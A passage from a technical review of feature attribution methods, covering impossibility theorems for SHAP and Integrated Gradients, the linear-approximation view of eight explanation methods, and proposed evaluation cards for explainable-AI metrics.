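The regulator's two examples support using contributions to give reasons for a refusal. Giving advice is harder because it involves steps such as paying off a card or waiting a year, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a step only if the model is nearly linear over that distance. An applicant with many missed payments may be on a plateau, where having one fewer would make no difference but clearing them all would. Nair and colleagues likewise reject LIME for notices when the refused and accepted applicants are far apart and a local linear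 model fits poorly. Advice also depends on what the applicant can change. In their illustration, the main reason was the age of the credit record, which the applicant could do little about except wait.

### Methods that add up can hide the direction of an effect

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can support such advice. Their main theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because it is not complete. On $3a + b$ its scores add up to 4, while the output is only 2.3 above its value at zero.

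The theorem concerns two possible behaviours of the model near the input, for example rising or falling as a feature increases. It assumes that the models under consideration are flexible enough, as ReLU networks are, and that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood in question. Then for any rule that guesses the behaviour from the attribution alone,

$$P_{\min}(\text{correct} \mid \text{rising}) + P_{\min}(\text{correct} \mid \text{falling}) \le 1,$$

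where each term is the worst case over models with that behaviour. A coin flip achieves 1.

An example with one feature shows why. Let $f(x) = x$, and let $g(x)$ equal $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ beyond it. Both functions are 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But at the input, increasing $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$, so their gradients there are 1 and −1. The score of 1 is still a correct contribution for both functions, so the theorem shows only that contributions cannot answer a question about sensitivity.

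Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the gradient can always show whether a feature matters locally, provided the change is small enough, and that complete and linear methods cannot. How small the change must be depends on the model, because a piecewise linear function can be flat at the input and start to climb just beyond it.

A worst-case theorem might not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether attributions had predicted the direction of the effect, or had predicted whether the output was unusually responsive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. They recommend defining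 the task and querying the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a relevant response more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues proved. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses a different argument to reach a compatible conclusion, that common explanations of single predictions are informative only under assumptions about how simple or robust the model is.

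### Every method fits a linear model somewhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including the plain gradient, all approximate the model with a linear function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error. The gradient and SmoothGrad add Gaussian noise to the input, and for the gradient this noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input scale the whole input towards zero. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off.

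Their "no free lunch" theorem states that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in some other neighbourhood. Its error there is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over the whole input space. This minimum is zero for a linear model, so the theorem cannot explain why the methods disagree on $3a + b$, where some return coefficients and others return contributions.

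Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover a linear model's coefficients, and *OpenXAI* uses the same standard. For continuous data, this standard favours the gradient and SmoothGrad.

Han and colleagues' experiment on a trained network is more informative than their recommendation. The network predicted a country's life expectancy from 20 features. When they set the lowest-ranked features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise to those features, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The network and the explanations stayed the same, so the change of perturbation alone reversed the result. Results for other networks, a credit dataset and the highest-ranked features were consistent with this.

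### What a benchmark would have to report

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for any study that introduces a metric for explainable AI (XAI). Its twelve fields cover four subjects:

- **Identity:** the metric's name, the property it is supposed to measure, and whether the evidence comes from a proxy task, a user study or experts at work.
- **Scope:** the models and data, and every assumption, such as a meaningful baseline.
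- **Validation:** available code, tests of the metric, known failures, and how a method could score well without explaining better.
- **Relationships:** similar metrics, which result takes priority in a conflict and why, and when not to use the metric.

Any method can get a perfect score on the agreement metrics in *OpenXAI* for logistic regression by returning the gradient, and the entry on gaming for these metrics should include this. The sample card for the deletion curve includes a warning that a method could pick pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. On that card, deletion takes priority over insertion when the two conflict and the user needs to know which features are necessary for the model's prediction, as in a safety audit.

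Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, based on five choices they want researchers to disclose: what the absence of a feature means, which reference the method uses, which path it follows from the reference to the input, which perturbations count as local, and what quantity the method passes back through the network. Shanklin and colleagues ask for the comparison inputs, the judging rule, the method of combination, and a justification for the intended use. A card could list "faithfulness" as its property without that justification, and Gipiškis and Kurasova concede that their form does not show whether two papers mean the same thing by the word.

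The form also has no field for whether a high or low score is good. On the sample card, a sharp drop in confidence counts as a high score, although a sharp drop makes the area under a deletion curve small.
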